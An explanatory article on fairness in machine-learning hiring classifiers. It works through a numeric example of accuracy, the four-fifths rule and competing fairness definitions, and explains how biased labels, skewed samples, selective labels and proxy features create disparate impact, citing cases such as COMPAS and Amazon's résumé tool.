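# Fairness and accuracy in machine-learning classifiers, and how disparate impact arises from data

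## What do accuracy, fairness and disparate impact mean for a hiring model?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Employers use classifiers to sort job applicants into "select" and "reject", lenders use them to assess loan applications, and some US courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Research on fairness in machine learning studies how these models' decisions and mistakes affect different groups, especially protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination.

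A classifier can predict well and still select one group far less often than another. Much of this research concerns a trade-off, because narrowing that gap can make the predictions worse. In 2016 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that a hiring model can discriminate without anyone intending it, because the data it learns from already contains the disparity. Around the same time, computer scientists were writing exact definitions of fairness, and they soon found that a model can meet one definition while failing others.

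### From past employees to new applicants

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a review of companies that sell automated assessments, divides hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Its April 2019 sample included 18 vendors whose websites clearly described a predictive assessment for screening. The review covers whether each model learns from the client's records or the vendor's. The simplest case is an employer with records of its own staff.

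Each past employee is a row in a table. The columns include features, which are attributes the employer will also have for applicants, such as years of experience or a test score. The employer picks a target variable, a measurable outcome that stands in for being a good employee, such as a performance rating or length of stay. Each person's value for that outcome is their label. In the simplest version, the label is 1 for a good employee and 0 for anyone else.

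A learning algorithm searches for a formula that turns the features into something close to the labels. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give the method of least squares as a familiar instance. The algorithm might start with a weighted sum of the features and adjust the weights until the total of (r(x) − y)² over all past employees is as small as possible, where x is one employee's features, y the label and r(x) the score that the formula produces. If the employer had unlimited data, the best score would be a plain frequency:

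r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The algorithm approximates the share of people with a given set of features who turned out to be good employees. It has to approximate because no real employer has enough staff to calculate that share for every combination of features.

The formula uses an applicant's features to calculate a predicted probability. The employer selects anyone whose probability is at or above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest mistakes overall, because the employer then goes with the more likely outcome for each applicant. An employer that minds a bad hire much more than missing a good one should set the threshold higher.

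The procedure assumes that patterns among past employees also hold among applicants, and what the model learns depends on which employees are in the training data. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Amazon's original résumé-screening algorithm downgraded applicants from women's colleges partly because Amazon had trained it on a mostly male workforce.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of mistake

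Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Group membership is not among the features. The features place each applicant in one of four bands, in which the chance of being a good employee is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2.

| Chance of being a good employee | Group A: applicants | Group A: good employees | Group B: applicants | Group B: good employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
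| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 56 | 100 | 44 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome, here 56% for A and 44% for B. The example favors the model by assuming that its predicted probabilities are exactly right and that the labels are accurate, so anyone recorded as a "good employee" really is one.

With a threshold of 0.5, the employer selects the top two bands, which contain 60 people from A and 40 from B. Every applicant then falls into one of four boxes.

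| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, good employee (true positive) | 44 | 28 |
| Selected, not a good employee (false positive) | 16 | 12 |
| Rejected, would have been good (false negative) | 12 | 16 |
| Rejected, would not have been good (true negative) | 28 | 44 |

Accuracy is the share of people for whom the model's decision matches the true outcome. It is written P(Ŷ = Y), where Y is the true outcome and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the decision, 1 for select and 0 for reject. Accuracy is 44 + 28 = 72 out of 100 for A and 28 + 44 = 72 out of 100 for B.

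Both groups have the same accuracy because each has 60 people in the outer bands (0.8 and 0.2) and 40 in the inner ones (0.6 and 0.4). Decisions are right 80% of the time in the outer bands and 60% of the time in the inner ones, so each group gets an average of 48 + 24 = 72 correct decisions. No rule that uses the same features can be more accurate. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. If c is a person's probability, the lowest possible error rate is the average over everyone of the smaller of c and 1 − c, which is 0.28 here.

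Accuracy is a limited measure, though. Barocas and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts "no fatal traffic accident" would be right about nearly everyone but useless. In the hiring example, accuracy is 72% for both groups, but the mix of mistakes differs. A false positive leaves the employer with a poor hire, while a false negative turns away an applicant who would have done the job well. False negatives make up 12 of the 28 mistakes in group A and 16 of the 28 in group B, even though B has fewer good applicants to overlook.

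### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination by employers. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, for instance by demanding a higher test score from women. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) summarises Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as barring employers from using race, color, religion, sex or national origin as a basis for discrimination. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes disparate impact as a neutral employment practice that disproportionately harms a protected class. The idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the employer's intent does not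 matter. An employer can still defend such a practice by justifying it on business grounds.

The model in the example applies the same threshold to every applicant and has no access to group membership, so on its face it involves no disparate treatment. But it produces a large difference in selection rates, 60% against 40%. The four-fifths rule is used to judge whether such a difference is large enough to worry about.

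The rule comes from guidelines dating from 1978. In the version published by the EEOC (2024), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, federal agencies will generally take a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The calculation takes one line:

selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A = 40% ÷ 60% = 0.67

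Since 0.67 is below 0.80, the rule flags the model. With 60 people selected from A, the model would have to select 48 from B to reach 0.80.

This is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. If there had been ten applicants in each group, with six selected from A and four from B, the ratio would also be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap. With 100 in each group, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries if both groups really faced the same selection rate.

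The rule also uses the ratio of the selection rates rather than the difference between them. Selection rates of 10% and 5% are only five points apart, but the rule flags them because their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 90% and 75% pass, with a ratio of about 0.83, even though they are fifteen points apart.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that they are unconstitutional. OPM, which manages federal personnel, then dropped references to them from its hiring regulations, and the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion did not change the statute. The arithmetic is also useful outside the law, because researchers use the same kind of ratio as a looser version of a standard fairness definition.

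### Four definitions of fairness

Each of those definitions requires a different quantity to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, G is a person's group, S is the score (the predicted probability), and Y and Ŷ are the outcome and the decision as before.

**Demographic parity** asks for equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

One fairness criterion requires that applicants from either group have the same chance of selection. The example fails this criterion because the selection rates are 60% and 40%. In practice, researchers usually accept approximate equality, such as a gap of at most a few percentage points, or a ratio of at least 0.8, modelled on the four-fifths rule.

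Demographic parity appeals to people who think both groups have an equal claim to the jobs. The usual objection is that it ignores who is selected within each group. An employer could satisfy it by hiring the 50 highest-scoring people from A and 50 randomly chosen people from B. About 38 of the hires from A would succeed, compared with about 22 from B. Barocas and colleagues worry that this careless selection would then give group B a bad track record.

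**Equal opportunity** looks only at people who would in fact be good employees:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity requires that good applicants have the same chance of selection, called the true positive rate, in either group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. One of their main examples is lending, where people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of receiving one in either group. The model in the hiring example fails this test too, because it selects 44 of the 56 good applicants in A (79%) and 28 of the 44 in B (64%).

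**Equalized odds**, from the same paper, adds the corresponding demand for people who would not be good employees:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The true positive rate and the false positive rate must both match between the groups. The false positive rates here are 16 out of 44 (36%) for group A and 12 out of 56 (21%) for group B. Good and bad applicants are both more likely to get the job if they are in group A.

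Equal opportunity and equalized odds both depend heavily on the target variable, Y, because it defines who counts as deserving. If the performance ratings used as Y are unfair, equal true positive rates measured against them are weak evidence that the model is fair.

**Calibration** concerns the scores, where the other three definitions concern decisions:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

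People with the same score should be equally likely to turn out to be good employees, whatever their group. The example meets this condition. In each group, 12 of the 20 people with a score of 0.6 are good employees. Of those with a score of 0.2, one in five is good in each group, 4 of 20 in one and 8 of 40 in the other. An employer who takes a score of 0.6 to mean that six in ten will be good employees is therefore right about both groups.

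So this model is calibrated and equally accurate for both groups, and it makes as few mistakes as its features allow. But it fails the four-fifths rule, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

### Why a calibrated model can fail the other tests

A model can estimate everyone's chances correctly and still overlook good applicants from group B more often, because good applicants are distributed differently across the bands in each group. In group A, 32 of the 56 good applicants are in the top band and 12 are below the threshold. In group B, 16 of the 44 are in the top band and 16 are below the threshold. Good applicants from B more often have records that usually belong to weaker applicants, and the model has no other information about them.

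One can reasonably say that the model is still fair. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied decisions on whether to detain defendants before trial, and showed that a single threshold for everybody is the best rule when no fairness definition restricts the choice. They add that it satisfies one important understanding of equality, since it holds all individuals to the same standard. The disagreement is over whether equal treatment of equal scores is enough when the scores themselves serve one group's good candidates less well. The formulas cannot settle that. (Satisfying the definitions that the example fails generally has a price in accuracy.)

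The pattern is not peculiar to made-up numbers. The best-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data, which cover 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and both sides turned out to be right about the numbers. The score was approximately calibrated, and its error rates were unequal at every cutoff. (The "positive" outcome here is reoffending, so it is the false positives that hurt the person concerned. In hiring it is the false negatives.)

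Chouldechova also showed why this was bound to happen. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, for the share of selected people who have the positive outcome. In any group, these four numbers obey

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the first factor differs between them and the second does not, so FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At any cutoff where a high-risk rating had the same PPV for both groups, their FPR, FNR or both had to differ.

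Equal PPV and calibration are closely related but different. In the hiring example, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but PPV is 73% for A (44 out of 60) and 70% for B (28 out of 40), because the people selected from A are more concentrated in the 0.8 band. The equation still shows roughly how far the model is from equalized odds. The factor p / (1 − p) is 1.27 for A and 0.79 for B. For both error rates to match at this level of imperfect prediction, the ratio of bad hires to good hires would have to be about 1.6 times as high among those selected from B as among those selected from A. It is currently about 1.2 times as high.

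Better prediction would close some of these gaps. Hardt and colleagues stress that a perfect classifier, one with Ŷ = Y, always satisfies equalized odds, because it selects every good applicant and no others. It would not satisfy demographic parity unless the base rates were equal. In the example, a perfect classifier would select 56 people from A and 44 from B, a ratio of 0.79, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule. The real model's ratio is lower, at 0.67, because the threshold rejects everyone with a 0.4 or 0.2 chance of being a good applicant, and group B has 60 people in those bands while group A has 40.

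## How can training data make a hiring model discriminate when nobody intends it?

The hiring example has so far assumed that the labels and predicted probabilities are accurate, but an employer that trains a model on its own records cannot count on either. The standard account of what can go wrong is Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (*California Law Review*, 2016). It deals with data mining, the use of algorithms to find patterns in large sets of records, which includes training a classifier. Barocas and Selbst argue that the resulting discrimination can be unusually hard to trace to its source because programmers rarely choose it.

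*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), presented to the EEOC that July, uses examples from hiring to go through the steps of building a model. The employer chooses a target variable, labels its past employees, gathers the records and decides which features to include. Any of these steps can put one group at a disadvantage.

Employers test their models, usually by validation. They set aside some of their records, say a fifth of past employees, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the labels of the people they set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It is much worse at catching the problems below, because the employees set aside come from the same files and had the same managers. As Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC, an employer with biased data has no unbiased data to compare it with, so "standard tests of validity will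 report good performance".

### Choosing what to predict

Reasonable people will disagree about which target variable best captures a good employee, and Barocas and Selbst point out that some choices can affect protected groups more than others. The effect is often not obvious in advance.

Suppose the employer in the example counts people as good only if they do good work and stay for two years. Suppose also that its past employees fell into the four bands in the same way as the applicants, and that half of the good workers from group B left early because they had long commutes. In the 0.6 band, 12 of the 20 employees from each group did good work. All 12 from A stayed, but only 6 from B did. The model cannot see group membership, so it calculates a single chance for the whole band:

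(12 + 6) ÷ 40 = 0.45

That is below the 0.5 threshold, so the model now rejects everyone in the band. The top band still passes because 40 of its 60 people succeeded. The employer selects 40 applicants from A and 20 from B, and the ratio of selection rates falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

Validation would not reveal a problem, because about 45% of the held-out employees in that band would also have done good work and stayed, as the model predicted. Validation tests how well the model predicts the target variable, and the employer has to decide separately whether that target is sensible. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues (2023) list this "target-construct mismatch" among the recurring shortcomings of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future.

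Before it trains the final model, an employer can try several definitions of a good employee that serve its purpose about equally well, and compare how many people from each group it would select under each definition. Barocas and Selbst think employers can avoid a disparate impact only if they make such comparisons at the very start.

### Labelling past employees

The algorithm treats every label as a fact, even when the label is someone's opinion. Barocas and Selbst describe two ways this can pass human prejudice on to a model. A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn to reject graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges if the employer has consistently rejected them. A model trained on performance ratings will learn to predict that disabled employees perform worse if managers have marked down those who worked as well as their colleagues.

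The same calculation applies if nobody from group B left early but managers gave poor ratings to half of B's good workers. The 0.6 band would again contain 12 recorded successes from A and 6 from B, and the model would again reject everyone in it. The two tables of data would be identical, so someone who had only the table could not tell whether the employer had chosen an unfortunate target or had unfair managers.

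Validation on held-out employees fails to reveal the managers' bias because the same managers rated those employees. In the slides for a talk, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas notes that a model trained on tainted examples would seem to perform well by standard methods. To correct the labels, the employer would need to know what an objective assessment would have been. It might get some idea from a measure that does not depend on managers' opinions, such as an error count, if the job produces one.

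An early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants. The program was meant to save work, and the school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies between the staff who did the screening. Franglen studied how they made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

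The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, A. Burke and J. Collier, alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

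The 90–95% correlation was in effect an excellent validation result, but it measured how closely the program copied the panel, and Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected a bias that already existed. The bias was not apparent from the school's overall numbers either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but nobody knew the corresponding share among applicants.

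St George's is an imperfect example of unintended discrimination. Franglen wrote the rules by hand, and they directly used applicants' sex and inferred race. Lowry and Macpherson report that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, but those who did failed to report the bias.

Labels can also come from the public. For a 2013 study, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched Google.com and Reuters.com in the autumn of 2012 for 2,184 full names, each with a first name given mainly to black babies or mainly to white babies. Many searches brought up advertisements from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company's 488 advertisements for black-identifying names and 48% of its 638 for white-identifying names. Chance alone would produce a gap like that less than once in a thousand times. Sweeney also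 applied the four-fifths calculation to the shares of advertisements that did not mention arrest, dividing 40% for black-identifying names by 52% for white-identifying names to get 0.77. Some people whose names brought up an "arrest" advertisement had no arrest record in the company's database.

An employer who looked up an applicant's name could easily have seen one of these ads. Sweeney suggested how the gap could arise without anyone planning it. An advertiser can give Google several versions of an ad, which Google at first shows equally often. Its software then favors the versions people click more. Each click is in effect a label. If users clicked on versions containing "arrest" more often next to black-identifying names, the software would learn to show those versions there more often, which would count as an improvement in a test that measured clicks.

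Sweeney could not confirm that this had happened because she had no access to the click data. Instant Checkmate said it had supplied the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first names. The study is good evidence of the disparity but does not establish its cause.

### Gathering the records

Even when the labels are fair, the sample can be misleading. An employer may have few records of a group because it used to discriminate, or because its recruiters never looked for candidates in some communities. Some people also have less access to the technology that generates records. Barocas and Selbst consider small samples especially worrying when different traits predict success in different groups. In their example, a few older employees excel at a job but have different credentials from their many successful younger colleagues, so the model will mostly learn to value the younger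 employees' credentials.

Suppose the employer's records for the 0.4 band cover 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. In those records, 36 of the people from A were good employees, and so were 8 of those from B, because they had a kind of experience that the features do not capture. The model gives everyone in the band a 44% chance of being a good employee and rejects them all, including the applicants from B, who would succeed 80% of the time.

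The mistake would barely change the model's overall accuracy. Rejecting everyone in the band is right for 56 of the 100 people in it, and selecting the ten from B would raise that to 62. Averaged over all the bands, the difference would be even smaller. Unlike with biased labels, the employer could find this flaw by checking the model's accuracy for group B separately. But it would have only ten records, and fewer in the held-out set, so it might reasonably attribute the result to chance.

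Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the most often cited case. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on interviews with five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

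By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common skills such as writing computer code, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways.

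Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because the models were biased and because they often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

A shortage of women in the data does not fully explain the result, because it makes a model's estimates for women unreliable, and these errors can be too high as well as too low. For the word "women's" to lower an applicant's score, either résumés with that word must have had worse labels on average, or the models must have given higher scores to applicants who resembled the typical past candidate. Dastin does not report what outcome the models predicted, so the case fits either explanation.

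### People the employer never hired

Even an employer with fair managers and plenty of records has no performance labels for the people it turned away. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that an employer can observe how a candidate performs only by hiring that candidate. Validating the model on held-out records does not help, because those records are missing the same people.

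The problem can also perpetuate itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a simple case in which a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts turns out well. The decision-maker then sees only successes and has no record of whether the other type would have done well too.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on a prejudiced manager's hires can favor the group the manager was prejudiced against, instead of copying the prejudice. Suppose 20 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, have recorded features that give them a 0.6 chance of success. Interviews, whose results are not recorded, reveal that 10 applicants in each group have a 0.9 chance and the other 10 have a 0.3 chance. The manager hires all 20 from A but, out of prejudice, only the stronger 10 from B. Of these hires, 12 of the 20 from A succeed,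 as do 9 of the 10 from B. What a model learns from these records depends on which outcome the employer trains it to predict.

| What the model predicts | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, using only the people hired | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 |
| The manager's decision to hire | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 |
| Performance, counting everyone else as a failure | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45 |

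(The table assumes that the model can see group membership. The true chance is 0.6 for both groups.)

Rambachan and Roth call the result in the top row bias reversal. The more prejudiced the manager is against a group, the stronger the few members the manager accepts, and the more the model favors that group. In the bottom two rows, the model inherits the manager's prejudice, which is the familiar result. Rambachan and Roth note that employers commonly train models on human decisions when they automate hiring, so inherited prejudice is a real danger.

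Bias reversal depends on strong assumptions. The manager must have useful information that is missing from the records and must hold the disadvantaged group to a higher bar, and the labels must be fair. The assumption of fair labels seems optimistic, since a manager who demands more of applicants from group B might well give them lower ratings after hiring them. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that biased decisions always produce a model with the same bias.

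In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman studied selective labels at a Fortune 500 company by building models to choose applicants for first interviews in consulting, financial analysis and data science. A standard model, trained to predict who would be hired if interviewed, cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 9.4% under the company's recruiters to 4.2%. A second model gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain, often people unlike those the company had interviewed before, and then learned from the results. It raised the share to 24.3% without being given a diversity goal.

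The estimated share of interviewees who were eventually hired was 10% for the recruiters, 32% for the standard model and 27% for the exploring one. The company never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so the researchers inferred the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. As a check, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were more lenient than others. Lenient screeners interviewed people whom strict ones would have rejected, and the lenient screeners' interviewees did no worse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* develops a similar idea into a general method, which uses the fact that one decision-maker may label someone whom another would leave unlabeled.

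A remaining weakness in this evidence is that the labels come from the company's own hiring decisions, so they would reflect any prejudice among its interviewers. Li and colleagues had data on performance ratings and promotions for only a small group of employees. Within that group, their models' scores appeared to track later performance better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

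### Describing some applicants too coarsely

The last step is feature selection. No employer can record everything that affects job performance, and the details it does record may describe one group better than another. Barocas and Selbst give the example of university reputation, which many employers weigh heavily although it may reveal little about a person's skills. If members of a protected group graduate from prestigious universities less often, such employers will overlook more of the group's capable members.

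The original hiring example already has this problem, even though its labels are perfect, because the features are not enough to identify the 16 good applicants from group B who fall below the threshold. Barocas notes in the slides that statistical reasoning itself can produce this kind of discrimination, without prejudiced decision-makers or a skewed sample.

Ordinary validation would miss the problem, and so would comparing accuracy, which is the same for both groups. The employer would have to compare the groups' true positive rates to see that something is wrong. Even then, the employer couldn't tell which detail is missing, because the held-out records contain the same coarse features as the training data.

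More detailed information about applicants can help. Barocas and Selbst mention companies whose tools used new sources of public data to find skilled people other employers had missed, and also made their clients' workforces more diverse. But such information costs money, while applicants list their universities for free, so an employer may decide that a better assessment of a small group is not worth the price.

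Barocas and Selbst also describe two other mechanisms, proxies and masking. A proxy is a feature that predicts job performance but also reveals group membership, as commuting distance can in a segregated city. In masking, an employer discriminates deliberately and uses a model to hide it. They consider masking a less pressing problem because unintentional discrimination is probably far more common.

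### Three claims about the data

People who say that disparate impact is "built into the data" may mean that the records contain past prejudice, that the sample misrepresents some groups, or that the records accurately reflect an unequal world. All three can be true of the same employer's data, but a remedy for one may not fix the others.

If the records reflect past prejudice, the labels are wrong, and group B's true base rate may be higher than 44%. Collecting more records will not help while the same managers assign the labels. The employer needs a different measure of performance or a fairer way of rating people. It may not be able to repair the old records. Barocas and Selbst write that there is frequently no obvious way to remove the effects of past intentional discrimination from the data.

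If the sample misrepresents some groups, the labels may still be accurate, and new ratings of the same people would not help. The employer needs records of people it has rarely hired or interviewed, like those the exploring model gathered in the study by Li and colleagues. To get these records, the employer has to accept some candidates it is unsure about.

If the records are accurate and the world they describe is unequal, the base rates really are 56% and 44%, and better ratings or larger samples would only confirm them. The employer can change how it selects people, which may reduce accuracy, or it can change the working conditions that produce the difference, which a model treats as fixed. Barocas and Selbst suggest more training, a family-friendly workplace and a culture more welcoming to groups that have been under-represented.

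The line between prejudiced records and accurate ones is not always clear. Barocas and Selbst describe a hostile workplace that makes some employees perform worse, which a manager then records accurately. The low ratings are accurate, but discrimination caused them. Changing the ratings would be a mistake, and the employer should fix the workplace instead.

In the testimony, Barocas and Selbst sort discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Models that are not good enough have faulty data or too little detail, which causes employers to overlook capable people, so employers have a selfish reason to improve them. Models that are too good make accurate predictions from real differences between groups. Employers gain nothing by giving up those predictions, and Barocas and Selbst expect that voluntary efforts may not go far enough in such cases.

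They nevertheless asked the EEOC to treat their testimony as a call for careful use of data mining, "not its abandonment". Human decision-makers also discriminate, and a well-built model might reduce that discrimination. The two recommended that the agency develop enough technical expertise to advise employers on the risks, since employers unsure of the risks might avoid the tools altogether.

### How much of the disparity comes from the model?

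Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021) that bias can come from a model's design as well as its data, because some designs do more harm than others with the same data. Hooker cites training length and differential privacy as two design choices that can affect accuracy for groups with few examples. Models often learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping training early can leave a model less accurate for a small group. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the model, usually by adding random noise, so the model can easily miss a pattern that appears in only a few records.

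Hooker also doubts that developers can fix every problem through the data. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises the argument, they would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes are involved in the harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. They rarely have both, and changing the model may be easier than collecting that information.

The running example supports the general point. Keep the data and the scores exactly as they were and change only the threshold. At 0.7, the employer selects 40 people from A and 20 from B, a ratio of 0.5. At 0.3, it selects 80 and 60, a ratio of 0.75. Accuracy is 68% in both cases. (An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not move freely between the two, but one that is choosing people for a cheap first test might.)

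Hooker's objection is strong against the slogan that bias is a data problem, but weaker against Barocas and Selbst, who count people's choices of target variable and features as causes of discrimination. Hooker adds the training procedure, which is not among the steps in Barocas and Selbst's testimony.

d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, make room for both kinds of cause. At each step of building a model they separate problems in the data from misspecification, meaning a poor choice by the modeller, and they add a category for failures in how people use the finished model. They also write that "a classifier alone does not discriminate", which Hooker would presumably dispute.

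The effect of the training procedure probably depends on the model. A weighted sum of a few features, like one the employer might fit by least squares, usually has a single best solution, and further training makes no difference once the algorithm has found it. A large neural network can fit the same records in many more ways, and these can treat a small group quite differently.

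## Why does deleting race and sex from the data leave the disparity in place?

Deleting race and sex from the data guarantees that two people with identical remaining features get the same score, but those features still differ on average between groups and often reveal the deleted trait. In the running example, the employer has already deleted race and sex from its records, and its model still selects 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

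### Redundant encoding

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls the practice of ignoring protected traits "fairness through blindness". It fails when the missing trait can be inferred from other data, which is called a redundant encoding. In the paper's example, deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study nicknamed "Gaydar" had found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own. A redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it is there.

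The four bands in the hiring example weakly encode group membership. Someone who guessed "A" for everyone in the top band and "B" for everyone in the bottom band, and tossed a coin for the rest, would on average guess correctly for 120 of the 200 applicants, or 60%.

Features that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it accurately. Suppose an employer's files contain 25 yes-or-no features, and each is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing a person's group from any one feature is right 60% of the time. If the features are independent within each group, guessing group A when most of the 25 are true and group B otherwise is right about 85% of the time. With 100 such features, the accuracy rises to about 98%.

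Independence is a strong assumption, though. Postcode, school and parents' income overlap heavily, so each new feature of this kind adds less information than the one before. Cheng found in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* that adding information from electronic health records revealed little more about patients' race and ethnicity, and that the estimates were still noisy. So a large dataset does not necessarily reveal race.

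### What an anonymised résumé still reveals

Some public employers remove names, gender and nationality from résumés before assessing them. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether language models could still infer an applicant's ethnic background. They wrote 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a section on community involvement, activities and interests. One version gave no cue to ethnic background, and the other 30 had explicit to subtle cues that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Every résumé listed English as its only language, because earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2026) had attributed such inferences mainly to the languages applicants list.

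Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, either assigned each résumé to a background or marked it as undetermined. They identified the intended group about 76% of the time. Every model was always right when the cues were explicit, but with subtle cues accuracy ranged from 9% for the weakest model to 69% for the strongest. Random guessing among the five groups would give 20%.

A model can infer an applicant's background without using it to score them. When the same models rated the résumés for suitability, any general difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100, although Chen and Xiao caution that the scores were too tightly clustered to reveal small effects. But these models were not trained on an employer's records, and a classifier that was would tend to use the cues if they helped predict its labels.

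Language models can also put a trait into a résumé that would not otherwise contain it. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 real profiles without names, ages or genders from a German job-matching company. They paired each profile with 40 names, split equally between German and Turkish and between male and female. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 each turned the 1,200 pairs into résumés. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier on the remaining words and tested it on résumés from profiles it had not seen.

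The classifier could reliably distinguish résumés written for men's names from those written for women's names, even though both came from the same profiles. It used small differences in the language model's choice of neutral words. Turkish and German names left a much weaker trace. An employer can't stop this kind of leak by deleting the name from a finished résumé, because the name has already affected the wording. Hiding the name from the language model before it writes should work better.

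### Commuting distance at Evolv

Commuting distance is a well-known proxy for race in hiring. Evolv, a company that built a tool to predict which employees would soon leave, found that the distance between an employee's home and workplace was one of the best predictors, according to Barocas and Selbst. Evolv knew that this distance could be highly correlated with race in a segregated city, so it stopped using it, though other companies continued to. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) instead credits Evolv's client Xerox with noticing the problem. Xerox had made sure that the system did not receive applicants' race, then realised that the system could discriminate without it.

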